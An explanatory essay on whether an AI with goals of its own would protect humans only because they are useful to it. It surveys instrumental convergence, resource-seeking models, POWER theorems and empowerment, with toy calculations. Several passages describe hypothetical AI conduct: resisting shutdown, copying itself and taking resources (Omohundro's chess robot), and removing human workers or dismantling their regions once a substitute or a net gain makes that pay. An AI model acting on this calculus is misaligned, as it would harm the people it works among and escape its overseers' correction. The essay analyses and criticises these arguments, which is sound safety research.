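# Would an AI system protect humans because they are useful to it?

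## The hypothesis and the ideas behind it

Instrumental protection means keeping an agent safe because its loss would set back the protector's own goals. An AI system might come to depend on people, and so protect them in this way, without caring about them. For example, a system might run in a data centre where a small crew of technicians replaces failed drives and repairs leaking cooling pumps. If the crew died in a fire, a long project that the system wanted to finish would stop within weeks. The system would therefore protect the technicians for the same reason that it protects the pumps. It would watch the smoke detectors, open the right doors when one went off, and object to a rota that put exhausted people next to live high-voltage equipment.

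The hypothesis is that this would happen widely, because AI systems with goals of their own would find capable agents, including humans, useful and would protect them for that reason alone. If so, people have some safety even from a system that nobody managed to make kind. But in the example, the system loses its reason to watch the smoke detectors once a robot crew can do the work for less.

### Goals that serve other goals

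An agent is anything that chooses actions for their likely outcomes. People, firms and some software are agents. To choose well, an agent needs a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. The data-centre system's world model might include the facts that a pump running hot will fail within days and that a technician who hears about it will come and change the bearing.

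A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal, as most people want a train ticket only to get somewhere. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Nobody gave it survival or theft as a goal, but it resists being unplugged because it could then play no more games. It also breaks into other machines, copies itself and steals resources because more hardware lets it play better chess.

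*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the lecture, lists the tendencies Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design. He expected them to model and improve themselves, turn their goals into explicit utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes), protect those functions from tampering and themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

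In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the general claim instrumental convergence. The claim is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology, and getting more resources. A few final goals are exceptions, such as the goal of using as few resources as possible, an example given in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*.

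Neither Omohundro's list nor Bostrom's includes protecting other agents. Both accounts mention others mostly as threats or sources of resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that where others hold resources, a system will have reason to get them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He came closest to describing a protective drive when he wrote that a system can insure itself by making copies or by creating proxy agents that promote its goals, but the system creates those agents itself. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources. He also observed that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need of its own intelligence, which is at least a reason to want the expert around.

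The omission makes sense given how Bostrom defined convergence. Survival helps with nearly any goal in nearly any situation, while protecting technicians helps only where there are technicians, they do something the system needs, and nothing else could do it with fewer resources. Still, one can derive the protective goal from the lists. A system with reason to preserve itself and its resources has reason to preserve whatever those depend on, and at present they depend on people. But the derived goal is more fragile than the goals it comes from. Bostrom allowed that someone might set up a situation in which promoting human welfare was an agent's best way to calculate more decimals of pi. He wrote that the agent's behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" if it later expected to get more decimals by destroying humanity.

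### The hypothesis in five links

Spelled out, the hypothesis is a chain, and each link can fail while the others hold.

1. The system represents other agents as agents. Its world model has to treat the technicians as beings that notice problems and act on them. A system that has learned only that pumps recover some hours after an alarm would go on predicting recoveries after the crew was dead.

2. It estimates what they contribute. Part of this is easy to see, such as the repaired pump. Much of it is indirect: the technician needs spare parts, the parts need a factory, and the factory needs a power grid with its own staff. The estimate should also include leverage, meaning here the extra effect a system has on the world by acting through other agents.

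3. It infers that losing them would cost it. This does not follow from the second link. If ten equally good technicians are waiting for the job, the loss of one costs the system little, however many pumps that one repaired.

4. It acts to protect them. For this the system needs the means, and protection has to beat the other uses of the same effort. A system might judge its technicians valuable and still leave the fire doors to someone else.

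5. It ranks them by usefulness. Protection costs something, so more of it goes where it buys more.

The fifth link closely resembles what Omohundro called the resource balance principle in his 2013 article. A rational system shifts resources towards the parts where a little extra would do the most good, until a little extra would do equal good everywhere. Omohundro was writing about subsystems such as memory and sense organs. Applied to a workforce, the same reasoning gives the best protection to whoever adds most to the goal for the resources used on them, whether or not they are human.

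People who find the hypothesis comforting tend to skip this last step. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, states the hopeful version directly. It imagines a superhuman AI whose only final goal is to learn and grow. Because humans supply it with information, electricity and electronic components, the AI would act to stop nuclear proliferation and dangerous research on viruses, by persuasion or, if necessary, by sabotage and coercion. The essay offers farming as a precedent, since people who needed protein bred and fed cows, pigs and chickens instead of hunting them to extinction. One reader replied that the animals have not done well under farming, and pointed to the male chicks of laying breeds, which farmers kill at birth because they will never lay eggs. The chicks illustrate the fifth link, because the essay infers the survival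 and well-being of humans in general from the usefulness of some humans, and that does not follow.

### Three routes to the same behaviour

A system could come to protect humans through explicit planning, reasoning through the links much as described above. Omohundro and Bostrom mostly have this sort of agent in mind. Its protection would be only as reliable as its estimates, and would end when they changed. If it learned that robots that can replace humans had arrived, it could change its behaviour the same day.

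An AI system could also protect humans out of habit, without calculating that they are useful. If developers train a system on long tasks alongside human partners, and it scores better whenever the partners stay able to help, it could learn a tendency to look after them. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* points out that many threats and opportunities call for fast reactions, which favours quick but possibly less accurate responses learned through reward over slower, more accurate planning. Planning can also turn into habit, as it does when a driver no longer has to think about the clutch. Because a habit is cruder than a plan, the system might keep protecting people after they stop being useful to it. It might also fail to protect them from a danger that never came up in training.

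Selection among AI systems requires even less of each system. Suppose many systems compete for hardware and customers, and some happen to behave in ways that keep their human supporters alive and willing to support them. Those systems break down less often or recover sooner, so they become more common. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds a model of this kind, in which no system has to reason about human welfare. Under selection, links two and three describe what happens to the population, and an individual system may contain no estimate of what humans are worth.

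So the five links are literally true only of a planner. For the other two routes, they describe what training or competition would have to reward. Seeing an AI system protect someone does not show which route produced the behaviour, or whether usefulness had anything to do with it. A system trained on human writing, for example, may be imitating the many rescues described in that writing.

### Self-interest and efficiency

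Discussions of the hypothesis often say that a system would protect humans out of self-interest, and the phrase runs together some very different things.

A language model can simulate self-interest. If asked to play the landlord in a rent dispute, it will argue like a landlord, though it owns nothing. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) writes that such a model contains representations of many social positions but suffers no material consequences when taxes rise or jobs disappear. When a chatbot says it would never harm the engineers it relies on, it may only be producing what an AI in a story would say.

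The chess robot has instrumental self-preservation, meaning it acts to stay in existence because it is more likely to achieve its goal if it does. Bostrom stressed that an agent can have this reason to survive even if it places no final value on its own survival.

Felt concern, finally, would mean that the system experienced its own fate, or someone else's, as mattering. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests such a feeling. He noted that people don't have a drive to fill in a tax return, although filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies.

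The hypothesis does not require an AI to feel concern or seek to preserve itself, but simulated self-interest would not be enough to support it. Bostrom pointed out that software able to copy itself or switch bodies may have little reason to preserve any one running instance, and that continuity of goals may matter more to it than survival. Even if such a system expected to be deleted next week, it would still have reason to protect the technicians as long as they were going to keep its successor running on the same project.

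"Efficient agent" could also be misread. Here it means an agent that contributes much to a system's goal for each unit of resource the system uses on it, so a technician who needs little and repairs a lot is efficient. In writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, an agent is efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predictably improve on its choices. A strong chess program is efficient in that sense relative to a beginner, who may dislike one of its moves but has no reliable way of finding a better one. The two meanings are independent, so a technician whose decisions any supervisor could improve on may still contribute a lot for the resources they use.

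### Butler and Waser

The idea that machines might treat us well because they need us is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the earth and that man would become to them what the horse and the dog are to man. He argued that people on the whole treat their animals well, and that "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", since their existence depends on ours. They would need humans to fuel and repair them, to turn dead machines into new ones and, above all, to build the next generation. Butler thought that if mankind died out, the machines would be at least as badly off as the people of Great Britain would be if every animal in the country died and all foreign trade stopped.

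Later writers like to quote Butler's remark about kindness, but he expected the dependence behind it to last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own. He thought that day very remote, but he also saw that people had an interest in bringing it about, because they would like nothing better than machines that make machines. His letter ends by calling for immediate war to the death against every machine. Some of this is plainly a joke, but the argument's structure is sound, and much later writing on the subject adds detail without changing it. For instance, Mark Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that caring for other agents may be an AI's lowest-risk strategy because the AI depends on fragile supplies and repairs.

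Mark Waser, an AI researcher, made a bolder claim that does not depend on machines being unable to reproduce. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Waser (2008) states that acting ethically is an attractor in the state space of intelligent behaviour for goal-driven systems. An attractor is a condition that a system tends to move towards from many starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. On this view, humans are basically moral, and when they behave badly it is because they lack foresight or intelligence, so a more intelligent agent should behave better.

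Omohundro used the same image of a bowl in 2013, but with rational systems at the bottom. He wrote that self-improving systems become more and more rational, which makes rational systems a kind of attracting surface. But he expected a rational system with a simple goal, such as playing chess, to behave like a paranoid sociopath fixated on that goal, so he wanted builders to add cooperative goals and governments to enforce laws.

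Waser's evidence from humans does not settle the matter. He quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who considers humans obligatorily gregarious because they have no alternative to living in groups as a survival strategy. A person who reasons well about a lifetime among neighbours of roughly equal strength will find many reasons to be decent. An AI system that could run its own power stations, or make as many copies of itself as it had work for, would not be in that position. Waser in effect partly concedes this by proposing to extend the definition of intelligence to include the desire to live and work in an inclusive community and improve life for all. As he says, intelligence defined this way would pose no existential risk, but the safety would come from a desire that somebody has to build in. An agent without that desire could be just as good at achieving its goals.

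### When keeping people pays

Butler's "until" and Bostrom's sinister turn both mark a moment when the balance tips, and it helps to have a way of writing the balance down. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, framed the choice between cooperation and conflict as a comparison of expected utilities, and argued that an AI which could not be confident of winning would also have less motive to fight. The bookkeeping below is in that spirit, but it is homemade: a device for comparing arguments, with no data behind it. A system does at least as well by keeping a group of agents as by removing them if

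B − U − R ≥ A + S − K

On the left, B is what the agents contribute to the system's goal, U is their upkeep, and R is the expected loss from the risk they pose to the system. On the right, A is the value of the resources that removing them would free, and S is what a substitute would contribute, minus its own upkeep and risks. K is what the system loses, once, by removing the agents and putting the substitute in their place, including the risk of doing so. Every term is measured in progress towards the system's final goal over the same period. The terms are all the system's own estimates, so it can misjudge them.

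Suppose the technicians contribute 10, cost 2 to keep and pose a risk worth 1. Keeping them yields 7. Removing them would free resources worth 3, and a robot crew would produce 8. If the replacement cost is 6, removal yields 3 + 8 − 6 = 5, so the AI keeps the technicians. If the replacement cost falls to 3, perhaps because another site has already got the robots working, removal yields 8, so the AI removes them. Their own work has not changed and is as productive as before, so they may have had no warning.

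With these figures, the two options are equal at a replacement cost of 4. The length of time the system considers matters just as much, because K is incurred once while the other terms may recur. If the figures from the safer case, where K is 6, repeat for a second period, keeping the technicians yields 14 over the two periods and removing them yields 22 − 6 = 16. Over n periods, the replacement cost would have to reach 4n to protect them. For a system that plans far ahead, then, a high replacement cost alone protects people only for a time. For the protection to last, the left side must be larger even without K, which means that people must be worth more to the system, net of upkeep and risk, than the freed resources and the substitute together.

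The inequality leaves out some options. A system might keep the technicians but lock them in, which would lower R and probably B. The inequality also gives different results for different people. If somebody contributes nothing, a substitute would have no work to do, so B and S are both zero and the condition becomes K ≥ A + U + R. That person is protected only by K, what the system would lose by removing them. Few people are in that position, because B includes indirect contributions. A technician's elderly father repairs no pumps, but the technician might well stop work if the system let the father come to harm.

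## Models of resource-seeking agents, and what they leave out

A system deciding whether to keep people around has to consider what their land, energy and materials would be worth to it if they were gone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to formalize Omohundro's argument about resource-seeking machines. In their model, the value of those resources determines nearly everything about the outcome. The model is small enough to describe in full, and it leaves out several things that might make people useful to a machine.

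### A universe in regions

The model universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At each time step, the agent picks one action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its present state and that action, so what happens in one region doesn't directly affect another.

The agent also holds a pool of resources, which can include machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. At each step it divides some of the pool among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines what it can do there. If it sends a drill and some fuel, for example, it can drill. Each action returns a set of resources, which may be smaller or larger than the set that went in. The returned resources and whatever the agent kept in reserve form the pool for the next step. What the agent does in one region affects the others only through the resources it brings back.

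The agent's utility function gives a number to every possible state of every region. Total utility is the sum of these numbers when the agent stops:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. Out of all the strategies that its resources allow, the agent follows one with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ comes to the same number whatever state the region ends in. It then has no final goal there, and anything it does in that region is purely instrumental.

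### Why an indifferent agent does not leave people alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action", so having more of them never hurts an agent. Extra resources help whenever the agent's best plan includes a step it could not take without them.

To make this exact, they define a cheap lunch as a plan for one region in which every step returns all the resources it used and at least one step also yields something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans elsewhere if it uses only resources those plans leave idle.

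Now suppose that people live in region h, that the agent is indifferent to h, and that it has a good plan for the other regions that takes nothing from h. If the agent adds a compatible cheap lunch in h, it can still carry out the original plan exactly as before, because everything borrowed for h comes back by the next step. Since the agent is indifferent to h, its utility from h doesn't change, and the enlarged plan scores just as well as the original. So if a compatible cheap lunch exists in h, at least one optimal strategy draws new resources from h.

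So far the agent has no reason either to hold back or to act. The second theorem gives it a reason to act when resources from h would allow a plan elsewhere that beats the best the agent could do without them. In that case, every optimal strategy draws resources from h. The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about h to a limited degree. Suppose that, by the agent's own standards, the best and worst states of h differ in value by 5, and resources from h would add 6 elsewhere. Every optimal strategy still draws resources from h.

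The proofs take a few lines each, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Their definitions are also too narrow to fit their own example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. Every step of a cheap lunch has to return everything that went in, so a plan that uses up steel to get electricity does not strictly qualify, however much electricity it produces. An agent that gains one resource and loses another does not obviously have "more resources". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion about power in general. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it might predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring.

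### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 1, a 0 or an X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but 1s count for more in some regions than in others, so each 1 in region i has a weight wᵢ.

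Suppose people live in region h, which is 1 0 1 1, and the only other region, g, is 0 0 0 0. The agent gives g a weight of 1 and h a weight of 0. If it left h alone, it would have to burn two of g's cells to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four cells in h, it can turn every cell in g into a 1 and score 4. The pattern the people in h had made does not matter to the agent, because a 1 and a 0 burn equally well. In general, as long as the other regions start with at least m 0s between them, an agent with no interest in h burns all of h's cells or all but one.

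An agent that cares about h does not leave it alone either. With a weight of ½ on h, the agent still burns everything there, because destroying a 1 in h loses only ½ and provides the energy to make a 1 in g, which is worth more to it. With a weight of 2, it spares the three 1s, burns a cell in g, and uses the energy to turn the remaining 0 in h into a 1, even if the people wanted it to stay a 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise expect real people to fare badly, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, while the agent pushes the world to an extreme.

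Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replied that it is unsurprising that an agent which cares nothing for humanity will treat humanity badly. He wrote that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He added that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could give h a large weight so that resources flow into the human region. He is right about where the weights come from, but in the example a weight of 2 did not preserve the 0. A large weight helps people only if it attaches to the states they want, and the model does not show how to arrange that.

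His other complaint is harder to answer. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that something would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The agent in the Bit Universe has no such values to restrain it. It maximises a single sum, so it will act for any net gain. The theorems are therefore informative about maximisers of that sort, but much less informative about an agent that has many goals or rules it will not break.

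### When cooperation beats taking

The authors expect the agent to trade and cooperate only as long as this brings it more than it could get by force or other means. They think Waser's view that cooperation is a convergent goal is reasonable as long as the machine is not much more powerful than the human race as a whole. Beyond that point, they expect it to do whatever yields the most. If it could gain far more by covering the land with robotic laboratories, and nobody could prevent it, it would do so with little regard for whether people could still live there.

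They also argue that a powerful machine would not leave the Earth in peace just because sunlight is easier to harvest in the asteroid belt, since it could exploit both. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, which they consider implausible. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold roughly 100 million joules, or about ten days' worth of sunlight.

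But the theorems are consistent with both trade and seizure. They show only that an optimal agent does something in h that yields new resources, and buying computer chips from the people who live there would count. Suppose that buying chips brings the agent a net 5 units a year, while dismantling the chip factories for their materials would bring 60 units once. Over ten years the purchases bring 50 units, so the agent dismantles the factories, but over twenty years they bring 100, so it keeps buying. A longer horizon favours trading with the people here because nothing replaces the factories, whereas it favoured removing the data-centre technicians because a robot crew would have kept producing in their place. Which case is more realistic depends on facts about people and machines that the model takes as inputs.

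The Bit Universe cannot show the difference, because its agent can only burn a region or rewrite it. No cell in h produces anything the agent could use later. The predictions about force and trade come from the paper's reasoning about a maximiser with more options.

### Neyer's objection

In the model, any resources the agent leaves idle carry over in full to the next step. Nothing wears out on its own, so the agent needs no spare parts or anyone to install them. Neyer's 2022 objection is based on this and two other simplifications: the agent knows everything about its universe, and it owns and uses resources but is not made of them.

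He concedes that each simplification does little harm by itself. A model can treat knowledge as another resource for the agent to collect, and decay alone would merely slow the agent's growth. But he thinks the simplifications hide something when combined, and the data-centre system shows why. If that system knew everything, it could plan around every worn bearing. If it were not made of hardware, a wrong guess about the power grid would cost it some income but would not destroy it. If nothing ever broke, it would no longer need the factory that makes the bearings. A real system consists of parts that fail, needs a supply of new ones, and does not fully know where they come from.

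Neyer proposes picturing such a system as a network of dependencies. Its reasoning depends on processors, the processors on a power supply, and the power supply on a power station. He asks whether the system should regard the power station as part of itself and, if so, why it should not also include the people who work there. Tracing the network to its end may take more computation than any system could perform. Each new resource also adds something to monitor and maintain, so the problem gets harder as the system grows.

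Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged two of these gaps themselves. Their agent is more or less omniscient, and they called its separation from its environment unsatisfactory. They could represent the agent's death only with an ad hoc rule that its actions stop having any effect once certain regions reach certain states. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents separated from their environment in this way "dualistic" and finds the same assumption throughout the best current theories of rational agency. It contrasts them with embedded agents, which are smaller than their environment and made of similar parts. Unlike a dualistic agent, whose boundary is set by definition, an embedded agent has to work out where it ends and can get it wrong.

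Drawing the boundary too narrow is a much worse mistake for the system than drawing it too wide. If the boundary is too wide, the system passes up resources it could have used, loses time, and perhaps falls behind its rivals. If it is too narrow, the system may destroy something that keeps it running. Neyer concludes that the system should err on the side of a wide boundary, which would include the power-station staff. He adds that agents on whom the system depends are less likely to compete with it or switch it off. Breakdown threatens a system whatever its final goal, so he calls supporting the agents in its dependency chain a convergent instrumental goal, one that Benson-Tilsen and Soares had not considered. The goal would last only while those agents stayed in the chain, and Richard Ngo, replying to the essay, expected automation to remove them gradually.

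Neyer's essay, by a self-described "autodidact outsider", makes an informal argument without a theorem. He describes what a better model would contain but does not build one. However, the central step of his argument can be tested with a little arithmetic.

### A thousand to one

Suppose that the system finds an electrical substation and cannot tell whether its own power supply depends on it. If the substation is irrelevant, stripping out its copper gains 1. If it is a hidden dependency, doing so loses 1,000. Write p for the chance that it is a dependency. The expected value of taking the copper is

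(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p

which is negative whenever p is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. So the system should hold back even if it is 99.8% sure that the substation does nothing for it. The figures are invented, but a large imbalance is plausible, because a system that cuts off its own power loses everything it would have achieved afterwards. Small risks also add up. A system that dismantled 1,000 things, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being a dependency, would have a 63% chance of destroying at least one.

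However, the threshold depends on the stakes. If the copper were worth 100 instead of 1, the system should take it at any risk below about 9%. The same threshold applies if the copper is worth 1 but a backup supply cuts the loss from 1,000 to 10. This kind of caution therefore gives the least protection to people who have something valuable or whose work is easily replaced.

The system can also investigate. If the chance of dependency is 1%, ten times the original threshold, the system should leave the substation alone and gain nothing unless it can learn more. If a survey would settle the matter but lower its payoff by 0.1, the system would find the substation harmless 99 times in 100 and take the copper, for an average gain of 0.89. Even an imperfect survey might be enough. One that detects 95% of dependencies and raises no false alarms leaves a risk of about 0.05% after an all-clear, which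 is low enough to go ahead. One that detects only 90% leaves a risk just above the threshold. People protected only by the system's ignorance lose that protection when it investigates, and a more capable system will probably investigate sooner. Donald Hobson, another reader of the essay, argued that an AI could have a very good idea of exactly which agents it wanted to support, and that humans would not be among them.

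Some ways of finding out whether something is needed are dangerous. The most direct test of whether anything depends on a substation, for example, is to switch it off. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a result about an extreme case, agents designed to approach the best possible performance in any environment they might face. Under the proof's assumptions, such an agent has to keep trying everything, and eventually it either causes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, or loses the ability to do so. But a system that can read wiring diagrams and delivery records, or ask the staff, can learn a great deal without switching anything off.

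Ignorance makes a system careful only if it knows it is ignorant. Aaro Salosensaari, who was otherwise sympathetic to Neyer, imagined an AI that doesn't know data centres are physical places. It copies itself into all of them, runs out of free computing power, and damages people's ability to build more. Similarly, a system that wrongly put the chance that it depended on the substation at 0.01% would strip it and then lose power.

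The same calculation can also favor removing people. If leaving a group alone carried a 0.3% chance that its members would destroy the system, again at a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from leaving them alone would be 3. Assuming the system could remove them safely, it should spare them only if the chance that it depended on them were above about 0.4%.

A system could also have reason to hold back from harming humans without having reason to help them, and Neyer's conclusion is about helping. Suppose that supporting the substation's crew takes 1 unit of resources, and that without support the substation has a one in ten chance of failing. Support then saves 1,000 × 0.1 × p, or 100p, on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 1%. If p is between 0.1% and 1%, the system would neither strip the substation nor help keep it running.

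Finally, the argument gives the system a reason to protect only what it might depend on. Neyer ends by recommending support for all complex agents around the AI, which goes well beyond his premises. For example, a remote village might lie in a valley that would make a good reservoir. If the reservoir is worth 1 to the system, losing something it needs would be a loss of 1,000, and the chance that anything it needs depends on the village is one in a million, then the expected loss from flooding the valley is 0.001, far less than the gain.

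## Other agents as a gain or loss of options

Neyer wanted a system to protect the agents it might depend on, but a system can also gain from agents it doesn't need. A data-centre system that runs well without a locksmith can still get its maintenance robots into more rooms if one is available. Researchers have two measures for this kind of gain. POWER is how well an agent could do from its present position, averaged over many goals it might have. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Both measures can also fall when another agent is present, because a locksmith can lock rooms as well as open them.

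### POWER and its theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defined POWER for Markov decision processes, a standard model of a single agent making decisions step by step. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step it picks an action, moves to another state (perhaps partly by chance), and collects a reward that depends on the state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts 81% as much.

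Write R for a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and V*(s, γ) for the most discounted reward that an agent with that function could collect starting from state s. POWER averages this over a whole distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E stands for the average. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being where it already is. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, so that POWER stays finite even for agents that care a lot about the distant future.

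Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good can only remain in that state, so its POWER is ½, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages ⅔. If the agent can reach n such states within one step, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

The theorems are about what is best for "most" reward functions, where "most" is counted over the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the outcomes. Say an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in room A or room B, and the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues generalise this count. If the options one action leaves open include a relabelled copy of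 the options another leaves open, the first action is optimal in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the second. The proof works by pairing versions, because whenever the second action is optimal, swapping the labels gives a version in which the first is optimal.

This result holds at every discount rate, but it needs exact symmetries that few environments have. A second result covers more environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run (the limit where γ = 1). These agents tend to end up where they can choose from more long-run outcomes, so they tend not to stay in any one state for ever. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads only to the game-over screen, while avoiding it keeps thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions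 therefore favour survival, though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

These results apply to optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent observes completely. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to extend to real systems, which are seldom optimal and never observe everything, but did not prove it. They also built an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most goals.

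The model contains only one agent. Other people, like doors and weather, are part of the rules that determine how one state follows another. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents.

One of their examples points towards protection instead. They suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, because doing so closes off options and opens no new ones. One could say the same of killing a technician. However, the robot can still break the vase later, whereas by then the technician may have left or switched the robot off. Sparing the technician can therefore close off options too, and in that case the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect the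 robot to do so.

### Two agents in a maze

To find out what a second agent changes, *Instrumental convergence* (Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, 2022) calculates POWER for two agents sharing a small maze, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The maze has 31 cells and the agents can pass through each other, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions. Each agent's reward depends on the joint position. For instance, the human's reward might be highest when the human is in the top left corner and the AI is in the bottom right.

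Harris and Suo first drew many random reward functions for the human and worked out the best policy (a rule for what to do in each position) for each one while the AI moved at random. They then froze those policies and worked out the AI's best responses to them under its own reward functions. Freezing them represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed. They then calculated both agents' POWER in every joint position and correlated the two sets of numbers. A positive correlation means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, and a negative one means that they tend to be bad for the other.

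If the two agents always receive the same reward, the correlation is exactly 1. Harris and Suo focused on unrelated goals, where knowing one agent's reward function reveals nothing about the other's. In that case the correlation was negative, at −0.54 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 for far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). For example, a short-sighted human in the same cell had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where the AI had more ways to go. In a smaller, open grid of nine cells, the correlation was about −0.5, and it rose to zero only when the agents' rewards were correlated at about 0.2.

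Harris and Suo then added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell. Short-sighted agents became less opposed (the correlation went from −0.54 to −0.45) because both did better when they kept apart. Far-sighted agents became more opposed (−0.32 to −0.45). The AI's POWER was now highest where it was about to be able to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's was much lower in those positions. When they varied the discount rate, they were surprised that this pattern appeared quite suddenly somewhere above 0.9, but they did not publish the figures.

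The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that an AI with unrelated goals will see people as rivals. As long as the agents could pass through each other, the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. The negative correlation came mostly from the AI's own position. In a well-connected cell, the AI could pursue its goals more effectively, and the human, still following a policy learned when the AI moved at random, did worse. The AI gained almost nothing from the human having fewer options unless it could physically block the human and also looked far ahead.

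The human in the maze also has no way to help the AI, since there are no doors to open, parts to replace or goods to trade. Two friends building a house together in a video game would often gain from each other's freedom to fetch wood, even if they wanted different houses. Without useful work for the human to do, the experiment was unlikely to find that an AI benefits from capable humans.

### Empowerment in place of the Three Laws

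Empowerment does away with goals altogether. It is the channel capacity between an agent's actions over some number of steps and what its sensors register afterwards. Channel capacity is a term from information theory for the most information that a sender can reliably get through a channel. Here the agent is the sender, its actions are the message, and its later observations are what comes out at the other end:

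empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the sequence of actions, S is the later observation, and I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is log₂ n, where n is the number of different observations the agent can bring about. A prisoner who sees the same four walls whatever he does has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Noise lowers empowerment, and so do poor sensors, because outcomes the agent cannot tell apart count as one.

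Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed using empowerment to guide robots. Under the three laws, which come from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, a robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm; must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. To follow them, a robot would have to understand words like "harm", which lawyers argue about and which may mean little to a machine with very different senses. But it can estimate empowerment without language, using only a short-range model of what actions lead to.

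Each law then has a rough counterpart. The robot maintains its own empowerment, which makes it preserve itself, because a broken robot influences nothing. It maintains the human's empowerment, which makes it protect the human. This also discourages it from overprotecting people, since someone locked in a padded room is safe from injury but has hardly any empowerment. The counterpart to obedience is that the robot stays open to influence by the human's actions. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with top-down attempts to define how a machine should behave. Salge and Polani did not claim to have a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treated these concerns as secondary to the robot's job.

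Game researchers have used the same idea to build companion characters. A companion based on coupled empowerment bases its actions on a combination of its own empowerment and the player's. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which an artificial agent was helpful when it maximised a human's empowerment and adversarial when it minimised that empowerment.

To see why such a companion protects the player, suppose a monster attacks. If the companion runs away, it keeps 3 bits of empowerment, but the player dies and has 0. If it stays to fight, it has 2 bits and the player also keeps 2. When the player's bits count as much as the companion's own, staying scores 4 and running scores 3, so it stays. It would run if the player's bits counted less than half as much as its own.

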